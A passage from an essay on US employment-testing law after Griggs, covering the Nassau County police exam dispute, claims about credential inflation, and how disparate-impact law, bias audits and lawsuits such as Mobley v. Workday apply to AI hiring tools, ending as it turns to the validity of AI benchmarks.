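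In January 1981, in the last days of the Carter administration, the government agreed to phase out the exam. A court approved the agreement that November as a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. The government had studies supporting the exam's validity, but because it settled, no judge decided whether they were good enough. Politics may have influenced the decision to settle as much as legal risk did, since an administration less sympathetic to the lawsuit was about to take office.

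For most of the 1980s, agencies filled many of these jobs without a common exam. In 1990 OPM introduced new exams for six groups of occupations, each combining a written test with a questionnaire about the applicant's background. The decree let agencies skip the exams for college graduates who had a grade average of at least 3.5 or had finished in the top tenth of their class. In 2000 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which monitors federal hiring, urged the government to end this exemption because it was inconsistent with hiring on merit. In August 2025 the Justice Department announced the end of the whole decree.

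### Changing what a test measures

An employer could keep testing and still reduce its adverse impact, because the gap between groups depends on the ability being measured. Suppose an employer using the General Aptitude Test Battery set its pass mark at the majority group's average, so that half of that group passed. On the cognitive score, 23% of Black applicants would pass, which is 46% of the majority group's rate. On the physical coordination score, 41% would pass, which is 82% of the majority group's rate and enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The employer could therefore avoid having to validate the test by switching scores, even though coordination predicted performance less well in the newer studies (a correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.21 for the cognitive score).

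A redesign can also improve a test. Consultants who worked on Ford's test for apprentices looked for alternatives with less adverse impact. In an account published by the EEOC, they reported that research had found video tests about as valid as paper ones, with smaller gaps between groups. They thought the gaps were smaller partly because video tests required less reading and partly because applicants found them more relevant and tried harder.

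The psychologist Linda Gottfredson rejected this reasoning in *Racially Gerrymandering the Content of Police Tests* (1996), arguing that the gap comes from the amount and complexity of the information people have to process, not from the format. Intelligence tests that require no reading also produce large gaps, while personality questionnaires on paper produce small ones. This is good evidence that paper is not the main cause, but unnecessary reading could still have a smaller effect. Whether reading is unnecessary depends on the job. If apprentices have to follow written manuals, a video test fails to measure a skill they need.

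Work samples did not remove the problem either. Sackett and colleagues report a white–Black gap on work samples nearly as large as the one on general mental ability tests.

### The Nassau County police exam

Nassau County, on Long Island, shows how difficult redesign could be. The Justice Department sued the county in 1977 over its police entrance exam, and under a 1983 settlement the county hired ETS to develop a new one. *U.S. Calls Testing Service's Defense of Exam Inaccurate, Deceitful* (Mirga, 1985) reports that 82% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants passed the old exam, compared with 63% and 25% on ETS's exam. The Black pass rate fell from 63% of the white rate to 40%.

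The Justice Department also attacked ETS's validity study, which compared test scores with job performance for 63 recruits. Government lawyers said that the full sample was 133 recruits and that the correlation was no longer significant once they included everyone. For that to happen, the correlation among the other 70 would have to be about 0.10 or less, assuming the two groups were otherwise similar. ETS's lawyer replied, as he had in the Golden Rule case, that a gap alone is not enough to condemn a test, but he did not explain why the 70 recruits were missing from the study.

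After litigation over another exam in 1987, the county and the Justice Department agreed in 1990 to develop the next one together. It had either to avoid adverse impact or to be validated. Gottfredson describes how a committee of ten experts, five of them hired by the Justice Department, went about it:

1. Experienced officers listed 156 skills and traits that the job required, of which the project judged 106 critical. Reasoning and judgment accounted for more of the critical skills than any other category.
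2. The committee assembled 25 trial tests, and more than 25,000 applicants took them in 1994.
3. It kept nine of the tests for the final score. Apart from one reading test, they measured personality traits such as achievement motivation and emotional stability.
4. It scored the reading test as pass or fail. To pass, an applicant had only to read as well as the weakest 1% of serving officers in the research sample, and failing did not disqualify anyone.

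The resulting exam had no adverse impact on women or Hispanic applicants and relatively little on Black applicants. The county's lawyer told the court that psychologists recognised it as "the finest selection instrument for police officers in the United States". Gottfredson accused its developers of emptying it of cognitive content to satisfy the Justice Department. Frank Schmidt, the psychologist behind validity generalization, predicted "a disaster" for any police force that used it. The dispute soon reached the newspapers, and *Nassau County's Police Entrance Exam* (Rachlin, 1997) presented both sides over three issues of a police magazine.

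In May 1997 Isabelle Katz Pinzler, the acting head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, answered the critics in Congress. In testimony published in the House Judiciary Committee's *Civil Rights Division of the U.S. Department of Justice* (1997), she said that the exam did have a cognitive part, the reading test, and that it predicted performance better than a cognitive test alone because it also measured traits such as flexibility and teamwork. She denied that the department was forcing other police forces to adopt the exam.

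Pinzler's claim could be true and still not rebut Gottfredson's. Personality measures can add useful information to a cognitive test, so the fair comparison was between the new exam and the same exam with a serious test of reasoning. A reading test that nearly everyone passes does little to rank applicants. Correlations between each trial test and job performance would have helped settle the matter, but Gottfredson did not find them in the project's technical report, which ran to some 200 pages plus appendices.

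Gottfredson's case also has a weakness. She reports that cognitive tests had a validity of only about 0.25 for police performance, even after correction, compared with 0.51 for similar jobs. She blames the low figure on the performance ratings, because supervisors rarely see officers at work. She may be right, but that would make the same ratings a poor way to judge the personality scales too. Her reports of semi-literate candidates among the top scorers came from officers who would not go public, and nobody said how many such candidates there were.

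The choice mattered because the county expected to hire no more than 3% of applicants. If it hired strictly from the top, its recruits would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean on the exam. Their expected performance would be 0.68 standard deviations above the average applicant's if the exam's validity were 0.30, but only 0.23 if it were 0.10.

Consent decrees still governed police hiring in Nassau and neighbouring Suffolk County in 2021. Newsday (2021) reported that Nassau's latest testing contract was worth up to $1.2 million. The contract required the firm, Aon, to compare the exam scores of officers hired over the previous 25 years with their job performance, evidence that had been missing from the dispute.

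Even specialists could disagree about which answers should count as right. Nassau's guide to its 2018 exam included a sample statement about preferring short articles to long documents. For *What's the right answer on the test?*, Newsday asked two psychologists how they would score it. One would have rewarded agreement because police work is active and practical, while the other would have rewarded disagreement because a taste for long reading suggests an open mind. The question's apparent relevance to police work could not justify either scoring key, though data on officers' performance could.

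### Did employers turn to college degrees?

O'Keefe and Vedder proposed that *Griggs* led employers, who feared lawsuits over ability tests, to require a college degree instead. In their view, young people then had to spend four years earning a credential that a short test could have replaced.

O'Keefe and Vedder's main evidence is a chart showing that the gap in median income between college and high school graduates was fairly stable for two decades before 1978 and then rose sharply. They chose 1978 as the dividing line because they assumed *Griggs* would take about seven years to affect the labour market. They calculated that if the ruling caused the entire rise of 20 percentage points, it shifted at least $175 billion a year to college graduates. They called these figures speculation and wrote that their paper did not "prove" the effect.

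Others were less careful. The historian Sherman Dorn recounts that he wrote a rebuttal because the columnist George Will had repeated the argument, accepting it "at face value". The James G. Martin Center's *We can thank the Supreme Court for credential inflation* (2014) presented the hypothesis as O'Keefe and Vedder's "conclusion". The center, under an earlier name, had co-published their paper.

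*Griggs* struck down a diploma requirement along with the tests, which is a problem for O'Keefe and Vedder's hypothesis. They recognise this and doubt that many degree requirements would survive a challenge, so their hypothesis depends on employers believing that degrees were safer in practice. That belief would have been reasonable for some jobs. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), a federal appeals court let an airline require its pilots to have degrees. But if courts were only more lenient about degrees than about tests, employers had much less reason to switch than if tests had been banned.

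The numbers are also weaker evidence than they look. O'Keefe and Vedder report that college attendance grew from 5.8 million in 1970 to 17.5 million in 2005, but the first figure appears to cover only full-time students. Total attendance was about 8.6 million in 1970, so it roughly doubled instead of tripling. Many other things could have widened the income gap after 1978, including foreign competition for less-skilled workers, which O'Keefe and Vedder also mention. Colleges had also been drawing more of the highest-scoring students for decades, which made a degree a better sign of ability regardless of what the courts did.

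The Slate Star Codex post *Don't Blame Griggs* (2017) adds an argument from employers' behaviour. A company that wanted a cheap measure of ability could ask applicants for their SAT scores, and a few well-known firms do, but the practice never spread. Medical schools already have every applicant's score on a standardized admissions test and still require a degree. One hiring manager replied in the comments that companies avoid asking for SAT scores because they fear even lawsuits they would win. That fear could explain why private firms don't ask for scores, but not why medical schools require degrees.

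A better test would check whether degree requirements grew faster in jobs where employers had relied on ability tests before 1971 than in jobs where they had not. Neither O'Keefe and Vedder nor Slate Star Codex attempted this. The federal government's special route for graduates with high grades is a documented case of academic credentials replacing an exam under legal pressure. Nassau County, by contrast, requires 32 college credits in addition to its police exam. The hypothesis probably describes some employers, but there is no good evidence that it explains much of the growth in college attendance.

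### Testing in other countries

If *Griggs* were the main reason for American employers' caution, we would expect employers elsewhere to test much more. In 2008, Brett Myors and colleagues compared the law on employee selection in 22 countries. Most banned discrimination, but few expected employers to produce the kind of validation evidence expected in the United States.

Their use of tests only partly matches this difference. In 1999 Ann Marie Ryan and colleagues published a survey of 959 organisations in 20 countries. Employers in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain reported using cognitive tests considerably more than American employers did, which fits the idea that the law discouraged testing in the United States. But German and Italian employers reported using them less than American employers did, though neither country had a rule like *Griggs*. National habits evidently matter a good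 deal. Slate Star Codex similarly notes that employers in Britain and Japan, like those in the United States, demand degrees for jobs that don't seem to need them.

### When a test replaces an interview

A firm that dropped its test usually still interviewed people, and relying on interviews did not necessarily help Black applicants. In the 1960s the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights quoted a study by an employers' research group, which found that interviewers whose experience was mainly with white applicants tended to underrate Black ones. Yet until *Watson* in 1988, an employer in much of the country faced less legal risk from an interview than from an exam.

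The economists David Autor and David Scarborough studied a change in the opposite direction. A national retail chain with 1,363 stores had relied on paper applications and managers' impressions. Around 1999, its stores began giving applicants a computerised personality test, each starting at a different date. Autor and Scarborough could therefore separate the test's effect from changes in the economy by comparing stores that had the test with stores that did not yet have it.

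Their 2008 article reports that workers hired with the test stayed at least 10% longer on average, and that managers fired fewer of them for misconduct. The test had no measurable effect on the minority share of people the stores hired, even though Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on it than white applicants.

Their explanation is that a test's effect depends on the judgments it replaces. Suppose the insurance company's interviewers already rate one group slightly lower on average, and a new test shows a gap of the same size. The test helps the company identify the stronger applicants within each group, but gives it no new reason to prefer one group to the other. If the interviewers had rated the groups equally, the same test would reduce the lower-scoring group's share of jobs. If they had rated that group lower by a wider margin than the test does, its share would rise.

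The result may not apply to ability tests, which produce much larger gaps than personality tests do. The jobs were also low-paid, and staying in them was a large part of good performance. Scarborough worked for Unicru, a company that sold such screening systems, but the staggered dates make the comparison stronger than most vendors' evidence.

### What publishers and consultants sold

Test publishers quickly understood that *Griggs* would change their business. In an ETS memorandum, *Some Implications of the Griggs Decision for Test Makers and Users*, Linn (1972) advised them to put more work into analysing jobs, developing criteria and checking whether tests predicted performance. He also advised them to look for features of a test that lowered one group's scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. Linn already saw that reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. He argued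 that publishers could not settle which definition was right, but could show their customers what each use of a test implied.

Some of this work predated the ruling. In the 1960s, ETS began a six-year joint study of bias in predicting job performance. ATD's *Study Explodes Employment Test 'Myths'*, an article in a trade magazine for training managers, welcomed the results and reported that written tests could predict performance if employers took the proper steps in choosing and using them. That condition matters because a publisher can supply a good test but can't make sure a customer uses it for the right job.

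Publishers also changed what they offered. By 2008, according to O'Keefe and Vedder, one firm sold more than 600 tests, most of them on specific computer or technical skills. Such tests have attracted few lawsuits because they are obviously related to the work. Other tests changed mainly in wording. An executive at the parent company of a large publisher told O'Keefe and Vedder that test makers were rewriting personality questions to refer to work, but that the tests "still measure the same underlying concepts". Applicants may be less inclined to sue over a question that mentions work, but the new wording is not evidence that the answer predicts job performance.

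Other sellers offered help with compliance. By 2019 IPMA-HR, which publishes tests for public agencies, was collecting results from its customers and sending them reports on adverse impact. This was an advance on the 1970s, when ETS did not collect results by race for its Illinois insurance exam.

Gottfredson reports that in 1996, after the Nassau exam, Aon invited other police departments to help develop a similar test and promised that continuing review by Justice Department experts "will provide a device that satisfies federal law". The offer was attractive because, under the rule on less discriminatory alternatives, once a court had approved an exam with little disparate impact, a department using a different exam had to explain why it had not switched. The NAACP made this argument to the New Jersey State Police and sued when the force kept its own test, which it had adopted a few years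 earlier under pressure from the Justice Department.

### Compliance that judges can see

The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered a general theory of this kind of response. Civil rights laws are vague about what employers must do, so personnel managers and lawyers devise procedures that look fair, such as written policies, formal evaluations and grievance offices. These procedures spread from firm to firm until they seem normal. Judges then begin to treat having them as evidence that an employer does not discriminate, without checking whether they work. Organisations thus help decide what the law that regulates them means, which Edelman called the endogeneity of law.

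Two studies support parts of the theory. In 1993 Frank Dobbin and colleagues traced the histories of 279 organisations and concluded that equal opportunity law drove the spread of formal promotion systems after 1964. In 2011 Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. Most of these structures were policies and procedures, not tests, so the findings do not show that judges deferred as readily to validity studies.

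The theory fits some testing cases better than others. The Nassau exam came with an elaborate job analysis and a long technical report. A federal court approved it in 1995, although the report left out the correlations that would have shown whether the exam worked. Judges were much harder to satisfy in *Albemarle* and when New York City redesigned its firefighter exam after losing a discrimination case. Two experts carried out an extensive job analysis for the new exam. DCI Consulting's *United States V. City of New York* reports that in August 2010 the judge accepted the job analysis but found the exam failed the other four of his five criteria.

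The main difference may have been who was in court. In New York the Justice Department was still suing the city and had good reason to look for faults in its exam. In Nassau the department had helped write the exam, so both parties before the judge wanted it approved. The 85 applicants who objected sued separately after they received their scores.

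## How does this law apply to AI hiring tools?

Many employers now let software decide which applications a person will read. An AI screening tool might compare résumés with a job posting, score recorded interviews or analyse how applicants play short online games, and then recommend some applicants over others. Legally, the tool is a selection procedure, like the Wonderlic test that Duke Power used. If it has adverse impact, Title VII requires the employer to show that it is job-related, whether or not the EEOC withdraws the Uniform Guidelines.

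The duty is harder to enforce against software than against a paper test. Duke Power's managers could read every question on the Wonderlic and score it with a fixed key. A company that subscribes to a screening tool usually can't inspect the scoring, and the vendor can change it with an update halfway through a hiring round. Hundreds of other companies may use the same tool. The vendor may also have built it to find people who resemble past hires, and those people won't necessarily do the job well.

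### What the software learns to predict

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how one vendor, pymetrics, built its models. Applicants played up to 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people already working in the role, added random profiles from its own database, and trained a model to tell the two apart. The model then recommended applicants who played more like the employees.

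The pymetrics method is a concurrent study without a measure of performance. Albemarle's psychologist at least asked supervisors which workers did the job better. An employer could improve the method by using only its best workers as examples, but the model would still learn anything else those workers had in common. If the company had always recruited from the same few universities, the model might learn how graduates of those universities play the games.

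Other tools learn from recruiters' past choices. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that records of these choices mix together applicants' qualifications, recruiters' preferences, and which applicants the recruiters happened to see. Predicting the choices more accurately does not show that a tool improves hiring or job performance.

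Suppose the scores from the insurance company's software have a correlation of 0.80 with its recruiters' past choices, and those choices have a validity of 0.19, the 2022 estimate for unstructured interviews. If the software copies the choices and adds errors of its own, its validity will be about

0.80 × 0.19 ≈ 0.15.

If it captures the consistent part of the recruiters' judgment and leaves out their random lapses, its validity will be about

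0.19 / 0.80 ≈ 0.24.

In the second case, the software is better than the people it learned from. In both cases, the vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.80, but that figure is weak evidence of how well the clerks will work.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform and been rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, according to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

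Workday replied that it only sold software. Title VII covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday was not considering hiring Mobley itself. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it found workers for its customers. But the statute defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she ruled that a vendor could be an agent if its customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

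Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly built a tool to screen out everyone who had attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it did not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the filter. Without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable. Lin also saw no legal basis for treating software differently from a person who reads résumés.

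This is a significant change from *Griggs*, in which the workers sued Duke Power, not the publishers of its tests. But Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. In the early rulings, she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability to proceed.

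The age claim became the largest part of the case. In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over forty so that they could join him. She reasoned in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that they shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on people their age. Workday objected that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software in the relevant period. That figure does not show how many an AI feature had scored.

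Age claims come under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Since *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older workers by showing that the practice relied on a reasonable factor other than age, without having to prove business necessity. A ruling on the age claim therefore might not clarify much about what evidence Title VII requires of an AI tool.

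Courts also disagree about whether job applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age law. Two federal appeals courts have held that they cannot, HR Dive reports. In January 2026, Workday relied on those decisions and argued that *Loper Bright* had undermined an earlier ruling in the applicants' favour from Lin's district. Lin let the claims proceed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

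On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the applicants could also sue under California's anti-discrimination law, even if they lived in other states and had applied for jobs there. The applicants alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday can be held liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. The state law matters more now that the federal government is retreating from disparate impact. Many software companies have their headquarters in California, so the law could apply to their tools across the country.

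Lin also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out people with disabilities by relying on signs such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. Workday told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that the company rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2026). Considering only qualifications is a weak defence to a charge of disparate impact, because Duke Power's diploma requirement was also based only on a qualification.

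### Who holds the evidence

The applicants have not been able to see those test results. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, advises companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias testing so that it gets the same protection.

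Companies will probably follow that advice, with mixed effects. A company that can keep bad results private has less reason to avoid looking for them, and some will fix what they find. But outsiders can't check the claim that a tool has been rigorously tested. When courts threatened ETS with liability for what it knew about its insurance exam, ETS could choose not to collect results by race. A vendor can now collect such results and keep them confidential.

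Beeler also ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' data on applicants. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that the ruling was based almost entirely on Workday's contract, under which each customer owns its data. The plaintiffs can demand the data from the employers instead, but some employers have told them to get it from Workday. The plaintiffs did get access to the workforce reports that Workday files with the government about its own staff, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring.

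On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject proposed class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Its filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), contain several arguments:

- For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that an AI feature scored them at all.
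- The three features at issue came from two different companies, learned from different data, and work only if a customer switches them on.
- The plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

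The third argument would be strong if it rested on a comparison of rejection rates for similar people and similar jobs. A few people's accounts of rejection don't provide that comparison, since most applications fail anyway. The fourth argument hurts the plaintiffs' case, but it partly reflects who controls the data. In January Lin said the evidence suggested that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", so they may share the blame.

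The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools have an adverse impact, and the question of whether they are job-related has not come up.

### The Eightfold suit

In January 2026 two job applicants tried another approach, suing Eightfold AI, which scores applicants for large employers, under laws written for credit bureaus. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* as a test of whether an AI score counts as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That 1970 law covers companies that assemble information about people for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. If it applies, applicants have a right to know about the report, see what is in it and dispute mistakes.

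The plaintiffs do not need to show that the tool treats any group worse, so they do not need the data that Mobley's lawyers have struggled to get. Their theory also does not depend on disparate impact. But a win would not necessarily lead anyone to validate the tool. The Act requires reasonable procedures to ensure that information is accurate. That requirement clearly covers a report that lists the wrong employer, but it is much less clear that it covers a prediction that someone will be a poor clerk.

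### What a bias audit leaves out

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first American law to require bias audits of hiring software. Each year an independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, the same ratio used in the four-fifths rule. If the tool produces scores, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require evidence that the scores predict job performance.

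Suppose 400 white and 200 Black people apply to the insurance company, which is choosing between two products. One gives every applicant a random number and recommends the top half. The other is an ability test with a validity of 0.30. Half of the white applicants pass it, and the groups' average scores differ by half a standard deviation.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio | Validity |
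|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 200 of 400 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ability test | 200 of 400 | 62 of 200 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The first row shows the average result. The random tool's ratio would fall below 0.80 by chance in only about one audit in a hundred, so the tool would nearly always look fair, even though it would be worthless for choosing whom to hire. The audit of the ability test would reveal a real problem, but the company still wouldn't know whether the test is useful enough to justify using it despite that problem. A bias audit addresses only the first step of a disparate impact case, so the company would also need validation, which addresses the second.

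Few employers have published even the audit. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites research that checked 391 employers and found that only 18, about 5%, had posted one. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the other 95% did not necessarily break it. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have read the definition narrowly, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

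The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has to find the violation first. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations.

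The audits that do exist are often poor. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and unclear methods.

### What other rules require

Most newer rules also concentrate on discrimination and leave validity to be argued about in court, if anywhere.

| Rule | Who has duties | What they have to measure or record | Evidence that the tool suits the job? |
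|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employers, and on Lin's reading vendors acting as their agents | Job-relatedness, if the tool has adverse impact | Yes, if there is adverse impact |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers | Impact ratios by race and sex, every year | No |
| California regulations (October 2025) | Employers and their agents | Four years of records; no compulsory audit | Yes, if there is adverse impact |
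| Illinois amendment (January 2026) | Employers | No compulsory audit; notice to applicants | No separate duty |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as scheduled for June 2026 | Developers and employers | Assessments of the risk of discrimination | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers and employers | Data quality, accuracy and risks | Not specifically |

California gives employers an incentive to test for bias but doesn't require them to. If someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that wants credit for its testing will have to disclose it, which may limit how often companies can rely on the kind of privilege Workday won. Mills also reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

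Colorado's act would also have required a company to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering a discriminatory outcome. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the act did not define what information an assessment had to include.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the tool itself. It classifies recruiting and screening software as high-risk. Providers must use representative data, manage risks and put the system through a conformity assessment before they sell it. Employers must oversee the tool and monitor its results. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but this doesn't guarantee validity, because a model can be highly accurate at reproducing an employer's past choices. These duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

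### One vendor, 156 employers

A pooled audit can also miss adverse impact. Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on an audit that combines data from many of a vendor's customers. Bommasani and colleagues examined what adverse impact such audits can miss, using 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company supplied the data but could not veto the research.

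Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The researchers also examined each position separately, counting a gap as adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and was statistically significant. Because they were running hundreds of tests, they corrected for gaps that would appear significant by chance.

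The models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about 11% of positions and on Asian applicants in about 5%. These positions were popular, so they received 26% of the applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful one, they would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants.

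The totals look better because gaps in different directions cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs, but could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. The Guidelines call for employers to measure impact job by job, so the researchers' method is closer to existing law than the pooled audit is. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the researchers think they undercounted adverse impact. They probably did undercount the number of people affected, but the effect on the rates is harder to predict, since people who report their race may differ from those who do not.

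The study also examined whether the same people were rejected everywhere. Paper tests could have this effect too, since someone who did badly on the Wonderlic at one firm would probably do badly at the next. But pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad morning could hurt a person's applications for nearly a year. In 42 cases, different companies even used the same model.

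Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The average position turned down 41.8% of applications. If all positions did so independently, the figures would be roughly

0.418⁴ ≈ 3% and 0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%.

This calculation ignores differences between positions. When the researchers accounted for these differences, they still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms.

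That comparison is weaker than it appears because the economists made their fictitious applicants about equally qualified, whereas real applicants differ. If some people are weaker candidates for most office jobs, good employers working independently will tend to reject the same people. Repeated rejection is therefore a sign of harm only to the extent that the models are wrong, and the study did not measure their validity. The study does show how much is at stake, since a vendor's mistake may follow an applicant to many employers, while someone misjudged by a manager at one company can try elsewhere.

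The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52, but people can't apply for every job. When the simulation limited them to jobs that similar applicants had sought, they needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below one in a thousand. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

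### When several vendors build one tool

A hiring system may combine one company's résumé parser, another's ranking model and a cut-off that the employer chose. Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed the research on such systems and analysed the laws of New York City, Colorado and the EU, but collected no new data. They identified a problem that an audit of any single component would miss.

Suppose the insurance company's parser can read 90% of white applicants' résumés and 80% of Black applicants', perhaps because it handles some layouts badly. The ranking model then recommends 50% of the white applicants whose résumés it receives and 44% of the Black applicants. The impact ratios are 0.89 for the parser and 0.88 for the ranking model, so both satisfy the four-fifths rule. For the whole system the ratio is

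(0.80 × 0.44) / (0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.78,

which does not. Each vendor could honestly report that its own product had passed.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to obtain the audit, but a vendor can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Audits also go out of date as vendors retrain models and employers change cut-offs during the year. The law does not make clear when a change requires a new audit.

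The insurance company can find the 0.78 ratio without seeing any code, by counting who applied and who got through, as employers did with paper tests. So Sharma and Molamohammadi go too far when they argue that, even if everyone cooperated, no single company could see enough to audit the whole system. The company does need the vendors' help to find which part caused the gap and how to fix it. The case for keeping applicant records, which the EEOC may soon stop requiring, is therefore stronger for AI tools than it was for the Wonderlic.

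### The psychologists' advice and the vendors' promise

In January 2023, SIOP, the industrial psychologists' society, published recommendations that applied the standards psychologists already used for other tests to AI-based assessments. Scores should predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when a person takes the assessment again, and be fair. Developers should document how they built and scored the assessment in enough detail for someone else to check it.

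The random-number tool would fail a consistency test, because an applicant who tried again would get a new number. A vendor could fix that by giving each applicant the same random number every time. The flaw would then be detectable only by following the first recommendation, which is to seek evidence that scores predict job performance, and no bias audit requires that evidence.

Vendors have a promise of their own, which is that machine learning can reduce adverse impact without giving up much validity. There is something to this. Take the 2022 estimates for structured interviews, with a validity of 0.42 and a white–Black gap of 0.23 standard deviations, and for ability tests, with a validity of 0.31 and a gap of 0.79. Assume that the two scores are uncorrelated within each group. The combination that predicts performance best weights each score by its validity:

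validity = √(0.42² + 0.31²) ≈ 0.522

gap = (0.42 × 0.23 + 0.31 × 0.79) / 0.522 ≈ 0.65

If the company instead gives the interview three times the weight of the test, validity falls only to about 0.50, while the gap shrinks to 0.47. With a pass mark at the white average, this change would raise the share of Black applicants who pass from 26% to 32%, still well short of four-fifths of the white rate. Software can search for weights like these across thousands of features, but the vendor has to check the result on new people, as AT&T did with its aptitude test.

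The law is unsettled on how far a vendor may go in using applicants' race to choose a hiring tool's weights. The 1991 Act bans adjusting scores by race, but a vendor can argue that setting the weights before anyone applies and scoring everyone by the same formula is closer to designing a test than to changing its results.

The pymetrics data are the best available check on the promise. The company tried to remove adverse impact from every model before using it, and outside researchers whom it paid confirmed that the seven models they inspected had this constraint. Yet Black applicants still faced adverse impact in about one position in ten. A model that recommends groups at similar rates in a vendor's sample can recommend them at different rates among a particular employer's applicants. Nobody has published a comparison of the company's recommendations with later job performance, so it is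 unknown whether the constraint reduced the models' validity.

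## Do AI evaluations measure what they are used to show?

Employers use AI software to test job applicants, but when developers and governments evaluate a general AI system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, the system itself is being tested. As with the tests at Duke Power and Albemarle, the evaluator has to say what ability the test is meant to measure, whether its content resembles the real task, and whether scores predict what happens in use.

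### Benchmarks, red teams and field trials

Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One well-known benchmark consists of graduate-level science questions, and in others the model has to fix bugs in real software. Developers publish benchmark scores with each new model to support claims that it reasons better, writes better code or does less harm than earlier ones.

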